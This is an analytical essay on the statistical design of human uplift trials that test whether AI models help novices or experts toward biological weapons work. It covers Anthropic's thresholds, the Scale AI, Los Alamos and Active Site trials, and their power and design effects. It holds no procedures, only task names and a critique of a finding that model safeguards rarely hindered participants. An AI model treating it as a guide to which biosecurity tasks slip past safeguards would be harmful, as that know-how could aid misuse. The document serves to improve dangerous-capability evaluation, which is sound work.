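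Anthropic then changed its threshold for critical failures. Mythos Preview's users averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have crossed the earlier threshold of 4.5, but Anthropic set the threshold for that trial at 1.8 on the grounds that the task involved a known, published procedure. That is a fair reason for a stricter standard, and Anthropic had said it might revise the threshold. But fixing a threshold in advance is meant to stop a developer from moving it as results approach it, and readers can't easily tell whether a revision was made for good reasons or for convenience.

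The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, so none of the 12 participants got below the new threshold of 1.8. This result was clear despite the small sample, because the size of a trial matters less when the result is far from the threshold.

### Plans in place of real attempts

Nobody in these trials obtained materials or carried out the procedure. The graded plan is a proxy for both, and it can overstate or understate how much a model would help.

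Scoring plans with a rubric can overstate uplift, because the rubric awards points for the steps a plan mentions, and language models tend to write fluent, thorough text that mentions many of them. Anthropic found signs of this in an automated test with a similar rubric. Mythos 5 scored 77% on a long virology task, below the 82% of the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that often skipped small steps that earned points, and did not think the model had become less capable. In a human trial, such a rubric would favour people whose model wrote at length, which OpenAI suspected had happened with its completeness scores in 2024.

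Anthropic describes written trials as substantially weaker proxies for the real world, where access to materials and tacit knowledge also matter. The Mythos Preview card adds that even if a protocol got full marks, a significant gap would remain between writing it and carrying it out.

The proxy can understate uplift because participants get no feedback from a real attempt. Someone in a laboratory would see a step fail, describe the problem to the model and try again. Participants in the trials handed in their plans without learning which steps were wrong, and their errors counted as final under the rubric. Anthropic lists an attacker's persistence among the things a written trial misses. It is uncertain how much feedback would help, though, because experts who tested Mythos 5 found that it recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors.

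A rubric score and the chance of success can also change by very different amounts. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 18 critical failures is equally likely and independent of the others. A group averaging 5.6 failures would then write a protocol with none about 0.12% of the time, and a group averaging 4.3 would do so about 0.7% of the time. Reducing failures by less than a quarter would make a sound protocol about six times as likely, although the chance would still be below 1%. These assumptions are too simple, since some errors are harder to avoid than others, but the example shows why an uplift ratio of 2 in scores does not mean that a real attempt would be twice as likely to succeed.

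More participants would not correct these problems. With 1,000 people in each group, the narrowest interval for Opus 4 would shrink from 1.8–3.6 to about 2.4–2.6, but it would still describe only the model's effect on the scores Deloitte gave.

The Mythos Preview trial included the model-only condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Working alone with extra tools, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for people who used it. With only five runs, the difference means little. But if people add almost nothing to what the model writes, a trial based on written plans measures much the same thing as an automated test. A capability screen could then predict the trial's results well and still be a poor guide to what people could do in practice.

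### Comparing one model with the next

Comparisons are most reliable within a single trial, where the models share a task and a control group. Opus 4's users outscored Sonnet 4's by 21 points. The 95% confidence interval for that gap excludes zero whether the margins are standard deviations (about 10 to 32 points) or 95% margins of error (about 4 to 38 points). But Anthropic had given participants an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released, which may explain some of the gap.

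Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were also tested in the same trial. Mythos Preview's users averaged 4.3 critical failures, and Opus 4.6's averaged 6.6. With groups of 12 and 10, this difference would be significant if the standard deviation were below about 2.6 failures, and a value that low is plausible. Anthropic says only that Mythos Preview's users did better on average, but uses the word "significantly" for the comparison with the control group.

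Comparisons between trials are much weaker. Anthropic compares the ratio of 1.97 for Opus 4.5 with the 1.82 for Opus 4 in an earlier trial of the virology task. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the control group with four days scored higher, at about 34% compared with 27%. Anthropic therefore divided each model's score by that of the control group in the same trial. If it had used the earlier control group for Opus 4.5, the ratio would have been 2.4, well over the threshold.

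Using separate controls is better because extra time helps both groups, but the comparison then includes random error from four averages. If each trial had about ten people per group and a standard deviation of 13 points, Opus 4.5's ratio would be 1.08 times that of Opus 4, with an interval from about 0.7 to 1.7, so the data would be compatible with either a large improvement or a decline.

The ratios differed between models and also between trials with different tasks and participants. Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.53 when novices planned the acquisition of a weapon and 1.82 when experts wrote the virology protocol. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, had ratios of 1.53 and 1.32 in the same two settings. The 1.53 figure came from a revised version of Deloitte's rubric, so even one model's ratio in one trial depends on which version the graders used.

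Critical failures are also hard to compare. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, against 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5, which taken literally means the newer model was less helpful. But its users were different people, and they had three days instead of four to fit in their 16 hours of work. The reported average for Opus 4.5 also changed, from 5.8 in one system card to 5.6 in the next. The two models scored almost the same on two of Anthropic's automated screens: 48.3% and 47.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and about 91% each on one of the long virology tasks. On another long task, the newer model scored 79% and the older one 84.5%. A researcher who treated the trials as ground truth might conclude that the screens had missed a decline, but the trials provide little evidence that there was one.

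The newer cards rely more on expert judgement and less on ratios. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, explains part of the change. Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so it now asks whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

One exercise for Mythos 5 paired six biologists with specialists in using language models and asked them to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were not. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert beat all the teams with one, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had made up for the difference in knowledge. It called the exercise its strongest evidence that the model might be approaching the higher level of danger. But if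 the two groups of teams were equally good, the teams without an expert would take the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would otherwise have been.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, and this time the specialists came out slightly ahead, though the graders could not reliably tell which reports came from specialists. The reversal is not good evidence of a change in the model, because individual ratings were just as uneven. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0 out of 4. With differences this large between raters, small panels can't measure the modest changes between recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, for example, describes that model as differing "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 on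 the full set of biological and chemical evaluations.

Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The writer Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the biology results from the model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Two scenarios had 16 participants each, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The equivalent estimate for Mythos 5 in the crop exercise was 72.5 days, but the scenarios were different, so the lower figure does not mean that the newer model was five times less useful.

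In that exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other believed they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. They had just spent two working days relying on the model, and were giving an opinion about what a control group would have done. That opinion may well be right, but we can't calculate a standard error for it. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher danger level, but asks what result would have counted as crossing it. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

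## The Scale AI and SecureBio trial: few people, many questions

Each participant in Anthropic's trials usually wrote one plan, so a group of ten people produced about ten scores. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI developers, instead ran a trial in which a few people answered many questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). ("In silico" means on a computer rather than in a laboratory.) The result is much more clearly positive than those of the 2024 trials.

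### Participants and results

The trial had two cohorts of biology novices, classified by their self-reported backgrounds. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. Another 47 people with technical training and some programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each. The questions came from eight existing benchmarks. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a typical multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

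All participants could search the internet, and those in the AI condition could also choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task set | Time limit | Questions | Without AI | With AI | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 1.5 hours | 60 | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 40 | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
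| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 40 | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours | 28 | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours | 18 | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment task | 5 hours | 1 | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 1 | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

People with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, including World Class Biology, a set of 20 short-answer questions that the table leaves out. The exception was Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key published paper for that task, and they think this left the AI with less to add. But only 15 people did the task, so chance could also explain the result. Scale Labs says in its summary of the trial that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks, but people with AI did no better on Long-Form Virology, the longest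 task.

The largest gap, on the DNA fragment task, also depends on very few people. The scores of 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it match 7 successes out of 9 and 1 out of 6, which adds up to the 15 participants the paper lists. If those counts are right, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.04.

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each coder to a task and a condition, but the other ten people alternated between working with and without AI from one task to the next. Because alternation is not random, the questions people answered with AI may have been easier or harder than the others. But the difference in difficulty would have to be very large to create a gap like the one on VCT. People might also have learned something from the AI that helped them on their next task without it, which would make the AI look less useful than it was.

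### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so AI made novices about 3.4 times as accurate, not 4.16 times. The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio. The paper labels its interval as an odds-ratio interval, and starting from 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, while a risk ratio of 4.16 would give 21%. If the rate without AI was exactly 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%.

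The adjusted rates are also lower than nearly all the scores in the table. The paper doesn't specify the model behind them, but statistical models of this kind often estimate success on a typical question rather than the average across questions. Suppose people get one question right 2% of the time and another 60%. The average is 31%, but the midpoint on the log-odds scale that such models use is 15%.

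The scoring rule also makes the ratio larger. Several of the benchmarks use the same all-or-nothing scoring as VCT, with 4 to 10 statements per question. Suppose a question has five statements, and a novice judges each one correctly 60% of the time without AI and 80% of the time with it. The chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% to 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, a ratio of 4.2, although accuracy on single statements rises by only a third. People with AI also did better on a measure Zhang and colleagues used that gives partial credit, so the all-or-nothing rule probably exaggerates the benefit but isn't the only reason for it.

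### The design effect

The ten people without technical training answered 206 different questions between them. The paper lists two participants per question for most benchmarks, but it is unclear whether that means two in total, which would give about 390 answers, or two in each condition, which would give about 790.

These answers are not all independent, because someone who is good at one question tends to be good at others. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity inflates the variance of an average. If each person gives m answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, then

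design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. If 10 people give 100 answers each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 1,000 answers are as informative as about 92 independent ones.

| People | Answers each | Total answers | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.1) |
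|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With ten people and ρ at 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 10/0.1 = 100, however many questions they answer. So it hardly matters how many answers the Scale AI trial collected. 390 answers carry about as much information as 81 independent ones, and 790 carry about as much as 90.

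*ChatBench* (2025) describes a study in which people recruited online each answered 13 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. With the same correlation, the design effect would be only 2.2.

### How alternating conditions helps

The calculation above applies to a single average, such as the accuracy of novices with AI. A comparison between conditions can be much more precise if the same people work in both, as in Amazon's trial.

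Suppose ten people answer 100 questions each, ρ is 0.1 and about 20% of answers are correct. If five people always have AI and the other five never do, the standard error of the difference is about 8.4 percentage points. If all ten have AI for half their questions, and it helps them all equally, the standard error is 2.4 points.

People don't all gain equally, though. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 10 points, this variation would add 10/√10 ≈ 3.2 points of uncertainty about the average gain among novices in general. The standard error would rise from 2.4 to about 4.0 points, and adding more questions could not bring it below 3.2.

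To analyse numerical features of participants' written responses, such as their length, Zhang and colleagues used a model that can account for all this:

y = μ + uᵢ + sᵢ × (1 with AI, 0 without) + vⱼ + ε

Here y is the measured feature of a response, and μ is the average for that benchmark and condition. The term uᵢ is how far person i differs from the average person, sᵢ is how far the effect of AI access on that person differs from the average effect, vⱼ is the effect of question j, and ε is the remaining noise. When the model failed to fit, the researchers refitted it without sᵢ. This assumes that AI access affects everyone equally, which can make the interval too narrow.

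It is unclear whether the analysis of accuracy included these terms, but the basic finding would probably hold even if it did not. For the interval around 4.16 to include 1, the standard error would have to be about three times the reported one, which means the analysis would have to have missed a design effect of about 9. That is unlikely in a trial where most of the answers came from people who worked in both conditions.

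A trial with ten people can't show how the benefit varies. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports the same problem in a trial where 5 participants tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers. The AI's benefit was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to investigate whether the AI helped in some fields but not others.

### When uneven skill adds noise

Differences in skill widen the spread of graded scores, but they do not add noise to every kind of result. Suppose luck and grading alone would give equally skilled people scores out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10 points. If skill also varies, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the total standard deviation is √(10² + 15²) ≈ 18 points. A trial would then need more than three times as many people for the same precision.

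The 2026 trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* is an extreme case. Eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 and nine of the ten using Beam scored zero, so the difference between the averages came from the other three people.

The situation is different when each person gives a single pass-or-fail result. Imagine a group in which everyone has a 20% chance of passing, and another in which one person in five is certain to pass and the rest are certain to fail. Skill is completely even in the first group and very uneven in the second, but the variance of a single result is the same in both:

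0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16.

With 50 people drawn at random from either population, the standard error of the pass rate is 5.7 percentage points. The usual formula for pass-or-fail results already includes all the variation caused by differences in skill.

That changes once people answer more than one question. In the second group, each person would pass every time or fail every time, so asking again would reveal nothing new. In general, if p is the average chance of success and people's own chances have a variance of V, the correlation in the design effect is

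ρ = V / [p(1 − p)].

If p is 20%, a correlation of 0.1 means that individual success rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. That seems plausible for novices who differ in education and experience with AI.

Even with one result per person, chance can put more skilled people in one group than the other. If one person in five can do a task, a group of ten will contain two such people on average, but four or more about 12% of the time. The standard error allows for this, but researchers can get a more precise estimate by testing everyone's skill beforehand and adjusting for it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions another approach, training all participants to use AI tools before the trial starts.

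The Scale AI participants may not have been typical novices. Most of those who answered the written questions were paid staff working on site, and some participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so the group may have got more out of the AI than ordinary novices would. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that results from people who are used to AI may not apply to those with less experience. One participant's notes mention past laboratory work, which might have helped in both conditions.

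### Experts and models alone

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, including VCT. The comparison favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each of these multiple-choice questions, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The margins are also uncertain. Even using the larger count of answers and treating every answer as independent, the confidence interval for novices with AI on VCT is about 20% to 36%, which includes the experts' 22.2%. The advantage over novices without AI is much more certain.

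On most benchmarks, the best model alone did better than people using AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants did not get the most out of the models. This is probably right for the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where models alone scored 49.2% and people with AI scored 25.3%. However, participants could not know in advance which model would do best, and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, people with AI did about as well as the average model.

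On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, participants with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. People seem to have added something here, but 27.8% is 5 out of 18, so the gap is about one question. Zhang and colleagues also stopped using this benchmark early because a few participants had found some of its questions online.

### A trial that shares its questions with the screen

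This trial used VCT, a capability screen, as its outcome measure. If researchers checked VCT against the trial, the results would agree partly because both contain the same questions.

A simple model shows how. Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions correctly, and people without AI answer a share b correctly. With AI, people copy the model's answer on a share c of the questions and otherwise do as well as before. Their uplift is then

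U = c(a − b).

If people copy the model's answer half the time and would otherwise score 5%, a model that scores 25% gives an uplift of 10 points, and one that scores 45% gives 20 points. The screen predicts uplift perfectly in this example, but only because people copy the model's answers. Participants in the trial did some of this. In about 80% of the sets of notes from the AI condition, someone described asking a model directly for an answer, although most also described checking what the models told them.

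If the screen and the trial use the same questions, they also share any errors in the answer key. A model that gives a wrong answer marked as correct gets undeserved credit on the screen, and so does a person who copies that answer in the trial. Researchers could avoid this by using half of a benchmark's questions for the screen and the other half for the trial. But both halves would still measure the ability to answer written questions about virology, so a high correlation across models would be weak evidence about laboratory work, as with Anthropic's written plans.

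An automated screen and a human trial can disagree even when they share tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) reports that every AI agent tested beat the median expert on all three of its tasks. In the Scale AI trial, nobody scored on one of those tasks, with or without AI. The agents ran the whole task themselves, whereas the novices had to work out what to ask for. The screen alone would have overstated the uplift in this case.

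Liu and colleagues also ran a more independent check on their benchmark. In three laboratory experiments, a robot followed scripts written by the model o4-mini-high and assembled DNA. This shows that good answers on that task can work in practice, but it doesn't show that a novice could get the same result.

Results for physical work were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the full workflow in Active Site's laboratory trial. The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) treats the two trials as complementary, with Scale AI's measuring knowledge and reasoning and Active Site's measuring physical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written benchmarks and laboratory work. It recommends measuring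 separately how much AI helps people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, carry out physical work and recover from failure. The Scale AI trial mostly covers finding information, planning experiments and solving problems.

### Published criticism

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with help from AI models, raises several objections to the trial, including that accuracy remained low even with AI, at about 17%. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the questions are very hard and the scoring is strict. The experts scored only 22.2% on VCT.

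The post also criticises the small sample and the participants' uneven backgrounds. Alternating the conditions largely deals with uneven backgrounds among the ten people who answered the written questions, because it compares each person with themselves. It doesn't solve the problem for the coders, who each worked in only one condition, or make ten people representative of novices in general. The post suggests going further and having people attempt the same question without AI and then with it. That would remove differences in difficulty between questions, but, as in Amazon's trial, it wouldn't separate the benefit of the AI from the benefit of more work.

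Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The post's strongest objection is that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger a refusal. It goes too far in saying that only Long-Form Virology had any potential for misuse, since ABC-Bench also includes sensitive tasks. But it is right that getting answers to questions the safeguards were never meant to block doesn't show that the safeguards failed.

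The 89.6% figure has two other problems. A language model produced it by searching participants' written notes for complaints about safeguards, so it counts anyone who didn't mention them as having had no difficulty. It also can't be a percentage of participants, because it equals 69 out of 77 and the trial had only 57 participants. The other percentages reported for the AI condition are also multiples of 1/77. The analysis probably counted each person once for every benchmark they worked on. If so, the ten people who answered the written questions appear several times each, and the figure has its own design effect.

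## The Los Alamos pilot: a handful of novices and three days in a laboratory

The participants in all the trials above wrote plans, answered questions or worked on computers. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot in which novices did the physical work. They recruited ten employees of the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of laboratory biology. Five, chosen at random, could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. The other five could use only the internet, without AI tools.

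Everyone tried to make common laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a routine procedure that took about three days. Each day ended with a checkpoint that participants had to pass before going on. Anyone who failed could try a second time. At the end, the researchers tested the samples for the protein.

| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
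| Passed day two, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Protein confirmed, either attempt | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

(The paper's text mentions only one extra control participant finishing on the second attempt, but its record of each person's results shows two, which fits the total of three.)

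The AI group did better on every measure of overall success, but its lead shrank from 40 percentage points on the first attempt to 20 after two attempts, and was also 20 points for confirmed protein. Two of the seven people who passed all the checkpoints, one in each group, had no detectable protein in their samples, so even in a real laboratory the checkpoints were an imperfect proxy.

Day two accounted for eight of the nine failures across both attempts, and everyone who reached day three passed, so the three checkpoints provided little more information than one would have. The day-two comparison also leaves out the control participant who failed on day one, and dropping people after randomisation can leave two groups that differ in skill. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing future procedures into independent segments, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the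 next.

Experts helped participants who got stuck, for instance with writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This kept people working, but it gave the control group human help that a lone attacker would not have, which probably raised the base rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating the control group's success as ground truth.

### What observers saw

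When OpenAI announced the collaboration, it expected voice and vision to speed up learning, because a novice could point a camera at the equipment instead of describing it. Volunteers who helped develop the trial used a version of ChatGPT with these features, but generally found it distracting and went back to text. Some disliked the voice or the frequent interruptions, and some had trouble positioning the camera.

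The model also kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none, which the researchers called the "red-button problem". This seemed to disappear when they switched to o1 with its "deep research" mode for the trial itself, but participants then complained that o1's answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed the work down.

*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes these observations as more important than the success rates. That seems right for this trial, because a few volunteers can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

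Such observations could also improve capability screens. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps or fails, then turning those moments into benchmark questions with text, images and sound. A test of whether a model can guide someone through unfamiliar equipment might predict uplift better than written virology questions do, but researchers would still need to validate it against trials.

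### What ten people can show

A one-sided Fisher's exact test on the first attempts, 3 successes against 1, gives a p-value of 0.26. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates, calculated with a method suited to small samples, runs from about −16 to 73 percentage points. After two attempts, the p-value is 0.50.

With five people per group, the only significant results are 5 successes with AI against 0 without it, 5 against 1, and 4 against 0. Suppose everyone with AI succeeds and one person without it does. There are 210 ways to choose which six of the ten people succeed, and 5 of them include all five members of the AI group, so the one-sided p-value is 5/210 ≈ 0.024. With 4 successes against 1, it is 26/252 ≈ 0.10.

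| True success rate without AI | True success rate with AI | Power with five people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 80% |
| 20% | 60% | 14% |
| 20% | 80% | 38% |
| 20% | 100% | 74% |
| 60% | 100% | 9% |

If the true success rates matched the pilot's first-attempt rates of 20% and 60%, a trial of this size would detect the difference about one time in seven. With a base rate of 20%, the trial cannot reach 80% power even if the AI makes success certain, because at least two of the five controls will succeed 26% of the time, leaving a difference too small to detect. With ten people per group, the trial would reach 80% power only if the AI raised the success rate from 20% to about 80%.

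Any significant result in such a trial shows a gap of at least 80 points. If the true gap is 40 points, any significant estimate will be at least double that. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* found that significant results in simulated trials also overestimated the true effect, by about 80% when power was 0.22.

The same limits apply to null results. Gupta and colleagues list a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift. If Anthropic divided them equally, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all four people in the AI group had succeeded and no one in the control group had, so the null result rules out very little.

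Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) states that the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills. The paper itself more cautiously describes the results as consistent with uplift and calls for more participants.

### Mechanisms or significance

Romero-Severson and colleagues admit that their sample was small. They also argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies in general, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They say researchers should instead record in detail what participants do, including the number and type of their mistakes, and try to learn how uplift happens.

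The *CONSORT 2010 statement*'s extension for pilot trials in medicine gives the standard advice against formal tests of effectiveness, and *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* (Lee, Whitehead and colleagues, 2014) favours estimates with confidence intervals. But a medical pilot is meant to prepare for a larger trial that will test effectiveness, and the Los Alamos pilot is small even for that purpose. *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* reports recommendations ranging from 10–12 people per group to 60–75. One success among five controls is compatible with a base rate from about 4% to 62%, which is too wide a range for planning the next trial.

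The argument is less convincing for larger trials. Differences between people are a reason to randomise more of them, and researchers can do that while still observing carefully. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that regulators and developers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Yet Anthropic set numerical thresholds for its trials, and any developer must eventually decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Observing that a model confused someone about a button doesn't show whether the model helped people overall.

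They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, since uplift is hard to see when most controls succeed anyway. This works if most people succeed with the AI. But if the AI raises success from 2% to 10%, most people in both groups will fail. One of their suggestions for making a task harder is to limit the time, which also changes how much uplift a trial measures.

### How the time window changes measured uplift

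Suppose AI doubles the rate at which people finish a task, and completion times are exponential. This means that someone who hasn't finished yet has the same chance of finishing in the next hour however long they have already worked. After time t, the shares who have finished are

without AI: 1 − e^(−λt)

with AI: 1 − e^(−2λt),

where λ is the rate of finishing without AI. If people without AI take 20 days on average, λ is 1/20 per day.

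| Time window | Finished without AI | Finished with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 1.95 | 2.05 | About 480 |
| 10 days | 39% | 63% | 24 points | 1.6 | 2.6 | About 65 |
| 60 days | 95% | 99.8% | 5 points | 1.05 | 21 | About 175 |

(The calculations use unrounded success rates and a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold.)

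The AI is equally helpful in every row, but the measured uplift varies widely. In the short window, the risk ratio is close to the true doubling of speed, but so few people finish that the trial must be very large. In the long window, nearly everyone finishes, so the AI appears to hardly matter when measured by the risk ratio but to have an enormous effect when measured by the odds ratio. The most efficient window in this example is about 20 days, when 63% of controls and 86% of people with AI have finished. A trial of that length needs only about 50 people per group.

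Medical researchers have the same problem. Some tuberculosis trials count how many patients have cleared the infection by a fixed date. Most patients on the standard treatment do, so showing that a new treatment is better takes a large sample. *Treatment effect measures for culture conversion endpoints in phase IIb tuberculosis treatment* points out that such a count also misses how quickly patients improved. *Implications of analysing time-to-event outcomes as binary in meta-analysis* found that using only success or failure, rather than the time taken, may be adequate when success is rare, but not when it is common.

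Comparing completion times directly avoids much of this. The log-rank test compares how quickly two groups finish, and its power depends on the total number of people who finish. According to the formula in *Power for the Log-Rank Test* (2026), the number of completions needed for 80% power when AI doubles the speed is

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 2)² ≈ 65.

In the 60-day window, that takes about 34 people per group instead of 175. In the 1-day window, it still takes about 450 because so few people finish. Active Site's eight-week trial compared completion times as well as success rates, and people with AI completed one of its tasks about six days sooner.

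Real completion times do not follow an exponential distribution. Nobody can finish a three-day procedure in two days, so a two-day trial would show no uplift however good the AI was. And some people may never finish without help. If success levels off at 30% in the control group and 60% with AI, the AI is giving people an ability they lacked as well as saving time. Only a long trial can distinguish this from a gain in speed alone, and the difference matters when judging the risk from an attacker who has months.

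Readers therefore need to know how long participants had. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often don't make clear whether people had a day or a week. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes the study period in its template for stating a result.

### What short windows leave out

Only the group with AI has to spend time learning to use it, so a short trial puts that group at a disadvantage. Suppose, in the example above, that people with AI spend the first day learning to use the model and make no progress on the task. In a three-day trial, 14% of people without AI would finish, compared with 18% of people with it. Without the lost day, 26% of the AI group would finish. In a one-day trial, the AI would look harmful. In a ten-day trial, the lost day would only reduce the share of the AI group that finishes from 63%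 to 59%.

Training participants beforehand reduces this problem. Most of the specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in a trial of a model's maximum capability should have AI training or already know the tools. But a short course may not be enough. METR notes in its essay that trials measure a model's capability together with people's ability to use it, and that many participants may be slow to learn.

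A short trial also leaves little time to recover from mistakes, and recovery is one of the things AI might help with most. In the software trial described in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, people working with AI agents recovered better when something blocked their progress. The Los Alamos pilot allowed a second attempt, but experts stepped in when people were stuck, so it cannot show whether o1 would have helped them continue. The control group caught up after the second attempt. If each attempt had the same chance of success as the first, the gap would instead have widened, with success rates after two attempts of 36% without AI and 84% with it. The experts' guidance, practice and chance could each explain the difference, and six people making a second attempt are too few to separate these explanations.

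Persistence can turn a small chance of success into a large one. As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the group with AI should number about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group needs at least 100 people. If each attempt also has a 1% chance of success, the attacker would eventually succeed about half the time. An AI that doubled the chance per attempt to 2% would raise this to about 67%. At the 1% rate, a group of 100 people making one attempt each would have only a 63% chance of producing even one success, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

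## The Active Site trial: 153 novices and nine full successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial that Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The trial put about 15 times as many novices in a laboratory as the Los Alamos pilot did, and gave them eight weeks instead of about three days. When the paper came out in February 2026, this was the largest public trial of AI help with physical laboratory work, but its main result depends on the nine people who completed everything.

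### Five tasks and 39 sessions

Active Site recruited people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before randomisation, to give them a common baseline. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

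The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid (a warm-up), growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The second, third and fourth tasks made up the "core sequence", and the primary outcome was success at all three. Participants got goals but no instructions, and chose materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

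The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result reflects a changing mix of models.

Several features of the design protect against bias. The researchers registered the primary outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. Participants handed in samples under secret codes, and two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

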